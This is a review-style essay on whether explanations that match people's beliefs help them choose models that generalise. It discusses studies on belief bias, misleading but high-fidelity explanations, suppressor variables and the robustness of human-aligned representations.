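An earlier experiment stopped people from using their beliefs by hiding the task from them. Gonzalez and Søgaard (2020), in *The Reverse Turing Test for Evaluating Interpretability Methods on Unknown Tasks*, asked people to predict the outputs of five text classifiers, with and without LIME explanations. Participants knew that two detected sentiment and hate speech, but were not told that the others detected a sentence's length, its tense, and whether its subject was singular or plural. The fuller account in González's doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-centered Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes 30 participants with some knowledge of computer science. LIME made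 their predictions significantly more accurate on the two familiar tasks and roughly halved the time they took. It had no significant effect on accuracy for tense or subject number. It was harmful for sentence length, because highlighting a few words cannot show that a classifier is counting them. The study was small, so it might have missed some benefit for tense and subject number.

### Did participants lose a shortcut?

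González and colleagues explain the fall to 0.52 with the psychological theory that people reason in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and analytical. The theory attributes belief bias to fast reasoning. Fast reasoning is enough to reject LOW, because it behaves so differently from what people expect. HIGH and MEDIUM both roughly match people's beliefs, so telling them apart requires slower analysis. Crowd workers have little incentive to slow down, since they earn more per hour by working quickly. The subject matter may also contribute, because psychologists have found that people rely more on their beliefs when a text is neutral, as Wikipedia articles usually are.

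This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw gradients compared the same two models on the same 120 questions and still chose HIGH 85% of the time. If MEDIUM's resemblance to human reasoning had been enough to mislead people, accuracy with gradients should have fallen sharply too, but it fell by only 0.04.

González and colleagues could reply that the shortcut still held with gradients. Gradients may have made MEDIUM's reasons look odd, while integrated gradients made the two models look alike. This is possible and would explain all four results. But then how well a model matches people's beliefs depends partly on the explanation method, so MEDIUM's better answers are not enough to show that it looked reasonable to participants.

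Half of the comments complained of irrelevant words. If people could not choose because both models' reasons looked sensible, we would expect them to say instead that the models were hard to tell apart. Integrated gradients may have made both models look unreasonable, leaving people to choose between two confusing displays.

The displays might have been confusing because people were unfamiliar with them. In the forward prediction experiment, people needed practice to make sense of integrated gradients, and they saw the model's real answer after every question. González and colleagues describe no such training in the selection task. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, since untrained people scored 0.95 with integrated gradients against LOW, but it might matter more when the difference between the models is small.

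That difference was much smaller for MEDIUM. HIGH's F1 score was 62 points above LOW's but only about 20 above MEDIUM's, so the second comparison would have been harder even for someone with no beliefs about the right answers. HIGH and LOW also share a design, while MEDIUM is a different kind of network. Replacing LOW with MEDIUM therefore changed the F1 gap, the weaker network's design and its resemblance to human reasoning, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

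People may also misread highlights for reasons unrelated to the model. Schuff (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked crowd workers how important highlighted words seemed, and found that features of the text and display distorted their answers. Adjusting the highlights to compensate, or replacing them with bar charts, reduced some of the distortion. The two attribution methods may highlight different sorts of words, so these distortions could have affected one more than the other.

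González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients gave the more faithful explanations. If so, an engineer who understands neural networks might have made good use of words that seemed irrelevant to crowd workers. The experiment did not select participants for such knowledge, so the 0.52 applies to lay people and may not hold for the developers who usually choose between models.

All of these explanations are harder to assess because González and colleagues inferred belief alignment from the models' performance rather than measuring it. They assumed that a model which answers more questions correctly is closer to what people expect. This is reasonable for the answers, since people mostly agree about what a passage says, but much less certain for the highlights. Measuring belief alignment directly would have been fairly simple. Before the experiment, a separate group of people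 could have answered the questions and marked the words they relied on, for comparison with each model's highlights. The researchers could also have asked participants how reasonable each display looked.

*HIVE* (2021), a method for testing explanations of image classifiers, includes a task that measures how much an explanation leads people to believe a prediction. In another task, people compare several explanations at once. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

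### What people might have chosen without highlights

The forward prediction experiment had a condition without highlights, but the selection task did not. The selection results therefore show which method worked better against MEDIUM, but not whether either method was better than showing people only the two models' answers.

A rough calculation gives some idea of what the answers alone might have achieved. Suppose that people can tell whether an answer is correct. They choose the model that answered correctly, and guess if both or neither did. Let $h$ be the share of questions that only HIGH answers correctly, and $m$ the share that only its rival does. People would then choose HIGH with probability

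$$h + \frac{1-h-m}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h-m}{2}.$$

The term $h-m$ is the difference between the two models' overall accuracy. HIGH answered about 75% of the questions correctly and LOW about 15%, so people would choose HIGH over LOW about 80% of the time. If MEDIUM's accuracy was 20 points below HIGH's, as its F1 was, they would choose HIGH over MEDIUM about 60% of the time.

On these assumptions, people could have achieved most of their success against LOW without seeing an explanation. Integrated gradients may have made them slightly worse at choosing between HIGH and MEDIUM, since 0.52 is below 0.60. The surprising result is the 0.85 with gradients. A 20-point gap leaves many questions on which both models are right, both are wrong, or only MEDIUM is right. To choose HIGH so consistently, people must have noticed something in the highlights besides whether the answer was correct.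 This could have been a real sign of better reasoning or just a difference in appearance, for example if the smaller network tended to produce more scattered highlights.

If people were choosing by appearance, their individual accuracy could have varied widely around the average of 0.52. For example, if half of the participants preferred HIGH's style of highlighting on every question and half preferred MEDIUM's, the average would be 0.50 even though nobody was guessing. González and colleagues do not report accuracy for each person, and with only about 12 people in each condition, a few people with consistent preferences could shift the average considerably.

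Non-exhaustive searches found no replication of either experiment. The closest later study, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), used images and did include a group without explanations. Participants, who had experience with machine learning, imagined a company choosing between two models for detecting buses and trains. One model had learned from correctly labelled photographs. The other had learned from photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses or trains, so it had become a car detector. Everyone first saw 32 example images with both models' predictions and confidence. They then answered three questions about which model to deploy at a station and twelve about which model was more likely to classify a particular image correctly.

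People without explanations were right 67.8% of the time. Others saw heatmaps from either Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Some saw heatmaps only with the example images, while others also saw them with the test images.

| Heatmaps | With examples only | With examples and test images |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
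| Artificial heatmaps designed to reveal the answer | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8%. SmoothGrad's 48.9% came closest, with a p-value of 0.010, but Im and colleagues required a value below 0.0083 because they made six comparisons. The study was small, with a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points on each figure, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

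Even the artificial heatmaps, which followed simple rules and almost gave the answer away, did not produce a significant improvement. They did help people describe the difference between the models. Among those who saw them, 41.7% mentioned how the models behaved on cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no heatmaps. Some people apparently noticed the fault but did not treat it as important to their choice.

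This study used different models, explanations and questions, so it does not confirm the 0.52. Its control group was useful because it showed that people chose almost as well without heatmaps. Without that comparison, Grad-CAM's 68.6% would look like evidence that heatmaps help people choose.

### Better on the benchmark

González and colleagues describe the selection task as choosing the model that will succeed "in the wild", but the instructions to participants mentioned no change of setting. Participants had to judge only which system was more likely to perform best. HIGH counted as the right choice because it scored higher on SQuAD, the source of both models' training questions. The task was therefore to identify the model with higher validation accuracy, as in the Grad-CAM experiment.

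The larger model may well be better on other text too, but the researchers did not measure this. They could have compared the two models on the passages with distractor sentences, which lowered HIGH's F1 by 13 points. They report no score for MEDIUM on those passages, so it is unclear whether the gap between the models would have grown or shrunk.

HIGH was also the correct choice in both comparisons and, according to the researchers, was always closer to human beliefs, so choosing by belief would not have led people to the wrong model here either. The fall to 0.52 therefore shows that people failed to identify the better model, but it cannot show whether they would choose a worse one because it matched their beliefs.

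## How agreement with intuition changes people's judgements

The experiment by González and colleagues did not vary belief alignment by itself. Other researchers have varied it directly by changing the reasons in an explanation or what its readers know.

### Belief and logic

Psychologists usually study belief bias with syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. González and colleagues trace the idea of belief bias to work including Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983). To separate the effects of belief and logic, researchers need arguments in which the two disagree. The earlier examples about birds and cats can be extended to cover all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions.

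| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No animals can fly. All cats are animals. Therefore no cats can fly. | No animals can fly. All birds are animals. Therefore no birds can fly. |
| Invalid | Some animals can fly. All birds are animals. Therefore some birds can fly. | Some animals can fly. All cats are animals. Therefore some cats can fly. |

A person who went by logic alone would accept valid arguments and reject invalid ones, whether or not the conclusions were believable. People with a belief bias accept believable conclusions too often, though psychologists dispute whether belief changes their reasoning or only their readiness to accept a conclusion.

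Dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast from slow reasoning, predicts more belief bias under time pressure because people have less time to analyse and correct their intuitive answer. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found this effect. People also analyse threatening or offensive arguments more than neutral ones.

These findings apply only partly to judgements of models. A syllogism contains everything needed to judge its validity, and participants are told to ignore whether they believe its conclusion. But the words a model relied on do not logically determine whether it will generalise, so there is no validity to assess. Beliefs about the subject are also legitimate evidence. Someone who rejects a classifier for relying on "Posting" is rightly using a belief about websites.

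Unlike calling the valid argument about birds invalid, preferring a model that matches one's beliefs is therefore not always a mistake. It becomes one when the person knows something that makes the match irrelevant, such as that the explanation is unfaithful. The effect of time pressure may well carry over to choosing between models, but none of the experiments below varied how much time people had.

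### Why finding errors takes prior knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, analyse when an explanation can help someone find a model's errors. They distinguish three functions of an input $x$:

- The task boundary $f(x)$ is the correct answer.
- The model boundary $g(x)$ is the model's answer.
- The model error $z(x)$ is 1 if $f(x) \neq g(x)$ and 0 otherwise.

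A person has their own approximations of $g$ and $z$. Forward prediction tests how well they know $g$, and asking them when to trust the model tests how well they know $z$.

Most explanation methods use only the model and the input. Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can help people predict the model's answer if they haven't seen it. Once they have seen it, the explanation cannot tell them anything more about the correct answer, or about whether the model is wrong, unless they bring intuitions about the task. "Intuition" here covers any relevant knowledge or belief, including mistaken ones. The proof rests on the fact that $x$ and $g$ completely determine the explanation $E$, so

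$$P(y \mid x, g, E) = P(y \mid x, g).$$

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but it can't tell whether the model should.

The equation assumes complete knowledge of $g$, which nobody can get from looking at a few predictions. If an explanation also gave some indication of the model's confidence, the alien might guess which answers were likely to be wrong without learning any English. The result is more convincing for explanations that show only what the model relied on.

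Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that can make such explanations useful. Intuitions about relevance concern which information the model should use. Someone might think, for example, that race should play no part in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Intuitions about mechanism concern how that information should affect the prediction. Someone who thinks education makes reoffending less likely would doubt a model that treated a degree as a sign of risk.

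Either intuition can be wrong. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helps to identify the fakes, though most people would call it irrelevant. Crowd workers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing "Chicago" highlighted might lead a person to work this out and form a new intuition. The word would probably be useless for hotels elsewhere, though the lack of detail might still reveal a fake.

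The theorems cover one prediction at a time. In tasks such as reading comprehension, people usually know the correct answer, so they can see that a prediction is wrong without an explanation. Choosing between models, however, requires people to anticipate errors on inputs they have not seen. An explanation can help by showing what the model relies on, but people still have to judge whether that will work on other inputs, as with "Posting" in the newsgroup experiment.

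### Changing the reasons but not the prediction

To test the role of intuitions, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age and education. Participants also saw an AI's prediction and which of the two features had influenced the prediction more. No real model produced these, so the researchers could choose any combination. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", which left those participants with little intuition to use.

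The other 136 people were first asked about education, age and income, and 70 gave the expected answers that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. Every profile paired a master's degree with an age of 23 to 26, or a middle-school education with an age of 46 to 49, so one feature always suggested a higher income and the other a lower one. The table shows how often those 70 people agreed with the AI.

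| Highlighted feature | Prediction for the young graduate | Prediction for the older person | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Above $50,000 | Below $50,000 | 90.71% |
| Age | Above $50,000 | Below $50,000 | 83.57% |
| Age | Below $50,000 | Above $50,000 | 25.00% |
| Education | Below $50,000 | Above $50,000 | 22.14% |

The first two rows have the same predictions and differ only in the reason. Highlighting age made the reason less relevant and reversed its logic, as if the graduate would earn more because she was young. Agreement fell by about 7 percentage points (10 of 140 judgements, p = 0.017), whereas changing the prediction reduced it by more than 58 points. Chen and colleagues point out that people could have rejected the predictions in the last two rows without reading the explanation. Most participants apparently accepted a sensible prediction even when the reason for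 it made little sense.

People who saw "A" and "B" agreed with 70.64% of predictions overall, compared with 54.32% for people who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on a model when they lack intuitions. However, the result depends on the mix of predictions, and half of them contradicted ordinary intuitions by design. If every prediction had matched those intuitions, people who saw the real names might well have agreed more often than the others. The profiles were also invented and had no true incomes, so the experiment cannot show whether intuitions helped anyone find errors.

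Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, matched the reasons to each person. Their 167 participants first made decisions without an AI, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. Participants then made 50 decisions with an AI's advice. The explanations showed a mixture of the person's weights and the AI's:

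$$v(\alpha) = \alpha\, v_{\text{user}} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{AI}}.$$

The explanation showed what the AI relied on at $\alpha = 0$ and the person's own criteria at $\alpha = 1$. The researchers used five values of $\alpha$, each for ten decisions, and told participants about the adjustment only afterwards. A higher $\alpha$ made the explanation more aligned with the person's criteria and less faithful to what the AI relied on, but did not change the AI's predictions.

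When predicting income, people agreed with the AI significantly more often once $\alpha$ reached 0.75. They also agreed significantly more often when predicting whether someone would want a second date, with agreement starting to rise at 0.25. Alignment also made participants more similar in how easily the AI influenced them. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change significantly, but they trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it.

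The result for reoffending fits the finding that threatening subjects prompt slower analysis, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Participants who were cautious about individual defendants still came to trust the AI more, and someone choosing a model to deploy might act on that general impression. After learning of the adjustment, 71.8% of participants in the reoffending task disapproved of it and 95.2% thought that disclosure was necessary.

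### Laypeople, experts and unfaithful explanations

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied faithfulness and alignment separately. Their participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, imagined advising an organisation on whether to recommend image classifiers. For each classifier, they saw a heatmap and a score from 0 to 1 for the heatmap's faithfulness. The score measured how often the explanation's simple approximation of the classifier gave about the same output as the classifier itself on slightly altered copies of the image.

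As in the income experiment, the models were imaginary. The researchers drew heatmaps over the right or wrong part of each image and gave each heatmap a very high or very low faithfulness score, such as 0.95 or 0.05. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

The researchers also controlled who counted as an expert. In one task, the models distinguished male monarch butterflies from females. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, that males have black spots on their hindwings, so the students were the experts. In another task, the models distinguished two lung conditions on chest X-rays, and nobody received a lesson, so the doctors were the experts. The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised the average score. Asterisks mark results that were statistically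 significant after correcting for the study's 36 tests.

| Change in the explanation | Butterflies, laypeople (doctors) | Butterflies, experts (students) | X-rays, laypeople (students) | X-rays, experts (doctors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right area, high faithfulness | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Wrong to right area, low faithfulness | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| Low to high faithfulness, right area | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
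| Low to high faithfulness, wrong area | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Alignment raised experts' trust by more than a point in all four comparisons. It also raised trust in a third task, telling monarch butterflies from viceroys, for which both groups received a lesson. The increases in that task ranged from 0.95 to 1.63 points, and faithfulness had no significant effect.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about laypeople is weak. Faithfulness had a significant effect on them in only one of four comparisons, and the students judging X-rays barely responded to anything. Nor did the experts ignore faithfulness. When the heatmap highlighted the right part of an X-ray, a high faithfulness score raised the doctors' trust by 0.82 points, more than the 0.32 for students. Its p-value of 0.0026 narrowly missed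 the corrected threshold of about 0.0014. (Han and colleagues give the threshold as 0.0001, but they calculate it as 0.05 divided by 36.)

The clearest error is in the second row. Participants knew from the score that the explanation gave almost no reliable information about the model, so the area it highlighted should not have affected their ratings. Experts still rated a model over a point higher when the heatmap highlighted the right area. This is the closest equivalent in these experiments to judging a syllogism by its conclusion. Laypeople avoided the mistake, perhaps only because they could not recognise the right area.

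This effect required very little expertise. Alignment influenced students who had just learned about the butterflies almost as much as it influenced doctors looking at X-rays. The same students barely responded to alignment on the X-rays, so the effect depends on what people know about the task rather than on their general expertise.

These figures come from small groups, and each combination of faithfulness and alignment appeared on only one image per task, so differences between the images could have contributed to the results. Han and colleagues also write that they kept only laypeople who had classified all four images incorrectly. They probably applied a different rule, because most participants remained in the analysis, and someone guessing between two answers would get all four wrong only one time in sixteen.

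### When people choose an adviser who disagrees

More alignment does not always make an AI more attractive. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisers argued as follows:

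- Go to the party, because being there shows you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because looking after a friendship includes not overextending yourself.

When participants were asked which adviser they would consult, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but recommended the option those values did not favour. Another 31% went to the one that shared their values and recommended the option those values favoured, and 29% went to the one that recommended that option but did not share their values. Perhaps people asking for advice want to hear something they have not already thought of, as long as the advice is based on what they care about.

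Another possible explanation is that some participants agreed with the adviser that was supposed to disagree with them. Park and colleagues inferred participants' favoured option from the questionnaire and did not ask them what they would do. Some people who valued caring for others may have wanted to stay at home anyway.

The preference also weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would say. Compared with their earlier choices, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their values towards the one that matched both. No adviser had a significant lead in the new tasks. The share of people who refused to use any of them rose as the AI's role grew, from 12% when it would only advise to 38% when it would act for them. Choosing a model to deploy is more like these later choices, because the model will face inputs that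 nobody has seen.

### Explanations that change what people find plausible

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations can change the beliefs people use to judge them. The study collected 3,000 ratings of answers to 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. Raters scored each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. The language model GPT-4o wrote the arguments.

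These arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances that might apply. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms. The table shows the average change from ratings given without any argument, first for social questions and then for general knowledge.

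| Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.26, −0.44 | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.75, −0.65 |
| Incorrect | +0.47, +0.45 | −0.49, −0.45 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised their plausibility ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against correct answers lowered theirs by more than a point. Oddly, arguments for correct answers also lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers suspect it is merely plausible. Alternatively, the two sets of raters may have used the scale differently, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Comparing arguments for and against avoids this problem, because both sets of ratings were new. The same answers scored between 0.63 and 1.12 points higher with an argument for them than with one against.

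Explanations can therefore change both what people expect a model to answer and how plausible they find the answer. In González and colleagues' forward prediction experiment, people learned from highlights to expect LOW's strange answers, but presumably nobody came to think that those answers were correct. The arguments in Palta and colleagues' study changed how plausible people found the answers. A written explanation could likewise make a model's answer seem more plausible, and so create some of the agreement that people then take as a reason to trust the model.

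Participants in that study did not choose between models, and their ratings do not show whether the effect lasts beyond the session. But the ratings suggest a problem with asking people how well a model matches their beliefs after they have read its explanations, because a persuasive model might score well by changing those beliefs. Chen and colleagues asked participants about their intuitions first, and Yang and colleagues estimated each person's criteria from decisions made without the AI. Both approaches measure beliefs that the explanations have not influenced.

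## When agreement with intuition is evidence of generalisation

People tend to trust models that match their beliefs, so it matters how often such models generalise. There are four cases, because a model can look right or odd to the person judging it, and it can generalise or fail to.

| | Generalises | Fails in use |
|---|---|---|
| Looks right | A review classifier that relies on "excellent" and "awful" | A film-review classifier that treats "unpredictable" as praise, used on car reviews |
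| Looks odd | A medical model that relies on age to interpret a blood pressure reading | A classifier that relies on the message header "Posting", used on websites |

Choosing the model that best matches one's beliefs works if the candidates are a sensible model that generalises and an odd one that fails, like the two newsgroup classifiers. But it also leads people to deploy sensible models that fail and reject odd ones that work.

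### The argument for trusting a model that looks right

The argument has four premises:

- People know which features determine the answer.
- Those features will still predict the answer in use.
- The explanation shows which features the model relies on.
- A model that relies on those features will use them correctly.

If all four are true, a model that looks right will generalise. Rejecting a model because it looks odd requires the further premise that no model can do well by relying on anything else.

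How much people know about the relevant features depends on the task. Chen and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer diagnosis, in which useful intuitions include where the prostate is and that dark areas may indicate a tumour. Most people lack this knowledge, though nearly everyone knows which words in a review express an opinion.

Features that cause the answer are more likely to remain predictive than coincidental ones, but a cause can lose its influence. For example, a defendant's past failures to appear in court might be less predictive of future ones once courts start sending reminders. Non-exhaustive searches found no study of how often the features that people consider causal remain predictive in new settings. The film-review experiment by Kaushik and colleagues offers some indirect support, since classifiers usually generalised better after training on reviews that people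 had edited by changing the parts they thought determined the verdict.

### Explanations designed to mislead

An explanation can also hide what a model relies on. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately created explanations that made an objectionable model look acceptable. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, using data on about 32,000 people from American state courts.

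Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students most wanted it to consider whether defendants had been in jail before and whether they had missed court dates. They most wanted it to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that relied on race and gender and left out the two features the students most wanted. It was right about 83% of the time on held-out data.

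They also wrote three simple sets of rules that imitated the model. These had high fidelity, meaning they nearly always gave the same prediction as the model. Each of 41 students saw one of these sets or the model's real rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
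| The model's own | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 9.1% and 88%. The students were misled even though they could take as long as they liked and the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

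The imitations worked because features are often correlated, so a set of rules can match a model's predictions without using the same features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two inputs that are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$. The model answers "yes" when $x_2 \geq 0$, but the explanation's rule is "yes" when $x_1 \geq 0$. The model and the rule agree on every example, so the explanation has perfect fidelity.

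This is a particular problem for predicting generalisation. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stop being equal after deployment, the model will follow $x_2$, but anyone who believed the explanation will expect it to follow $x_1$. Measuring fidelity on data like the training set cannot reveal this difference between the explanation and the model.

The experiment treated the model as untrustworthy because students who saw the real rules rejected it, so the students' opinion was also the standard for the right answer. It did not test whether the model would fail in use. The students' objection to race and gender was probably about fairness as well as accuracy.

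Letting people ask for different explanations may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could, for example, show how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

### A good model that looks odd

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model that does well by relying on an input unrelated to the answer. The answer $y$ is either 1 or −1, and the model receives two inputs:

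$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, such as interference in a measuring instrument. The first input contains the answer plus this noise, and the second contains the same noise alone.

Suppose the answer is 1 and the noise is −1.4. Then $x_1$ is −0.4, and a model that used its sign would wrongly answer −1. The best model subtracts the second input from the first, which gives −0.4 − (−1.4) = 1. The noise always cancels out this way.

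Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor. A model that had only $x_2$ would do no better than guessing, but the best model gives it as much weight as $x_1$, so a faithful attribution will highlight it. A person who knows that $x_2$ is unrelated to the answer might therefore reject a perfect model.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Typical blood pressure depends on age, so a model might need a patient's age to tell whether a reading is unusual. A doctor who saw "age" highlighted in an explanation might think the model had made a mistake. Haufe and colleagues add that a model might use a protected attribute, such as gender, in the same way, to remove irrelevant variation from another input.

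In practice, the noise in the two inputs would rarely be identical. If it has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

If $x_1$ is three times as noisy as $x_2$ and the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor gets 2.4 times as much weight as the input that contains the answer. Looking only at the most important features would therefore make the model seem even stranger.

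Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, integrated gradients and LIME all highlight the suppressor. Tests that erase an input and measure the loss of accuracy also give it importance. A few methods give it no importance, including one that measures how each input varies with the model's output. In the simple example, the output is always $y$, which does not vary with the noise.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that an explanation should call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the answer. Leaving out the suppressor would make this good model look right, but it would also hide the model's reliance on the suppressor, which affects whether it will generalise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.8 in $x_1$ and 0.5 in $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8 during training. Each model's accuracy can then be calculated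 from the equations.

| Model | Noise correlated, as in training | Noise unrelated in use |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on $x_1$ only | 87% | 87% |
| Relies on both inputs | 97% | 81% |

The model with the suppressor is better as long as the noise stays correlated. If two instruments picked up the same interference in the laboratory but different interference in the field, subtracting one reading from the other would add noise instead of removing it. The suppressor would then be a spurious feature, because combining it with $x_1$ would improve predictions in training but not in use. A person comparing these models needs to know that one of them relies on $x_2$ and whether the noise will stay correlated.

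Other predictive features look odd because people cannot recognise them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) changed photographs so slightly that they looked the same to people, but a neural network put them in a different category, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. The researchers labelled each altered photograph with its new category and trained another network on these photographs and labels. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so it must have learned real patterns that people do not notice.

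This shows that features can be predictive without making sense to people, but not that they will stay predictive after deployment. The test photographs came from the same source as the originals, and tiny changes to an image can disrupt such features. Haufe and colleagues warn that an expert might reject a correct explanation because the model relies on a pattern that nobody knows about yet. But the expert could be right to worry, because it is hard to predict when an unfamiliar pattern will stop working.

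### Are human-aligned models more robust?

If people's sense of what matters is a good guide, models that resemble people should cope better with unfamiliar data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), using 491 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how closely each model's internal representations matched over 425,000 judgements of image similarity from about 1,200 people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five most aligned models, the five closest to average and the five least aligned.

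| Test images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that often fool models | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The most aligned models did best on all three tests, but the least aligned models did better than those with average alignment. Making a model more like people may therefore reduce its robustness before increasing it.

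Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a similar U-shape for learning from a few examples. In their theory, a teacher tells a student which of two objects is more like a third. The teacher's answers are useless to the student if the two disagree on half of these comparisons, but if they disagree on nearly all of them, the student can reverse each answer. The theory would explain the results for real models only if the least aligned ones disagreed with people more than half the time.

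Model design could also explain the results. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. If the most and least aligned groups happened to contain better designs, their results would look like an effect of alignment.

The relationship was also much weaker across all 491 models than it appears in the table. After allowing for accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between a model's accuracy on these tests and how far its alignment was from average was only 0.17 to 0.24, which accounts for at most 6% of the variation between models. Alignment was better at predicting how well a model learned from few examples, but it predicted this less well for pictures of clothing and even less well for handwritten digits, which look unlike the photographs used to measure alignment.

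*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence by making existing models more aligned. The researchers adjusted one model to imitate millions of human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They used this model to label about ten million more sets of three, then fine-tuned other models on those labels. Before this training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it represented lizards as closer to other animals.

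The training improved accuracy on all four benchmarks in which the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on the photographs that often fool models. Models with only one labelled example per category improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. The researchers compared the same models before and after training, so differences in model design cannot explain these gains.

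Both studies used tasks that people are good at, such as recognising animals and everyday objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that human representations may not help with problems such as protein folding or drug design. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions, and may vary between cultures, so a model that copied them perfectly might not be desirable.

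Both studies measured whether the images a model groups together are the ones people find similar. A heatmap does not show this, so neither study shows that a model will generalise if its explanations look right. A model could group animals as people do and still have strange heatmaps, or its heatmaps could highlight the expected part of an image even though the model represents it in an unfamiliar way.

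In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained image models with masks that mark the areas a human expert considers important. This improved generalisation when the test images differed from the training images. However, how well a model generalised was not strongly related to how far its heatmap explanations moved towards the marked areas.

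Human knowledge therefore improved these models, but their heatmaps were a poor guide to which had improved most. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image. For example, a heatmap might highlight the lungs in an X-ray whether the model relies on signs of disease or on how brightly a particular machine shows lung tissue.

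### How much to conclude from a model's appearance

Even if looking right is evidence that a model will generalise, it may be weak evidence. Suppose that 90% of models that generalise look right, but so do 60% of those that fail. These rates are invented. If half of all candidates generalise, 100 models would divide up like this:

| | Generalise | Fail | Share that generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look right | 45 | 30 | 60% |
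| Look odd | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Before seeing any explanations, a person should give each model a 50% chance of generalising. If a model's explanations look right, that chance rises to only 60%, because most models that fail to generalise also have explanations that look right. If the explanations look odd, it falls to 20%, because few models that generalise have odd explanations.

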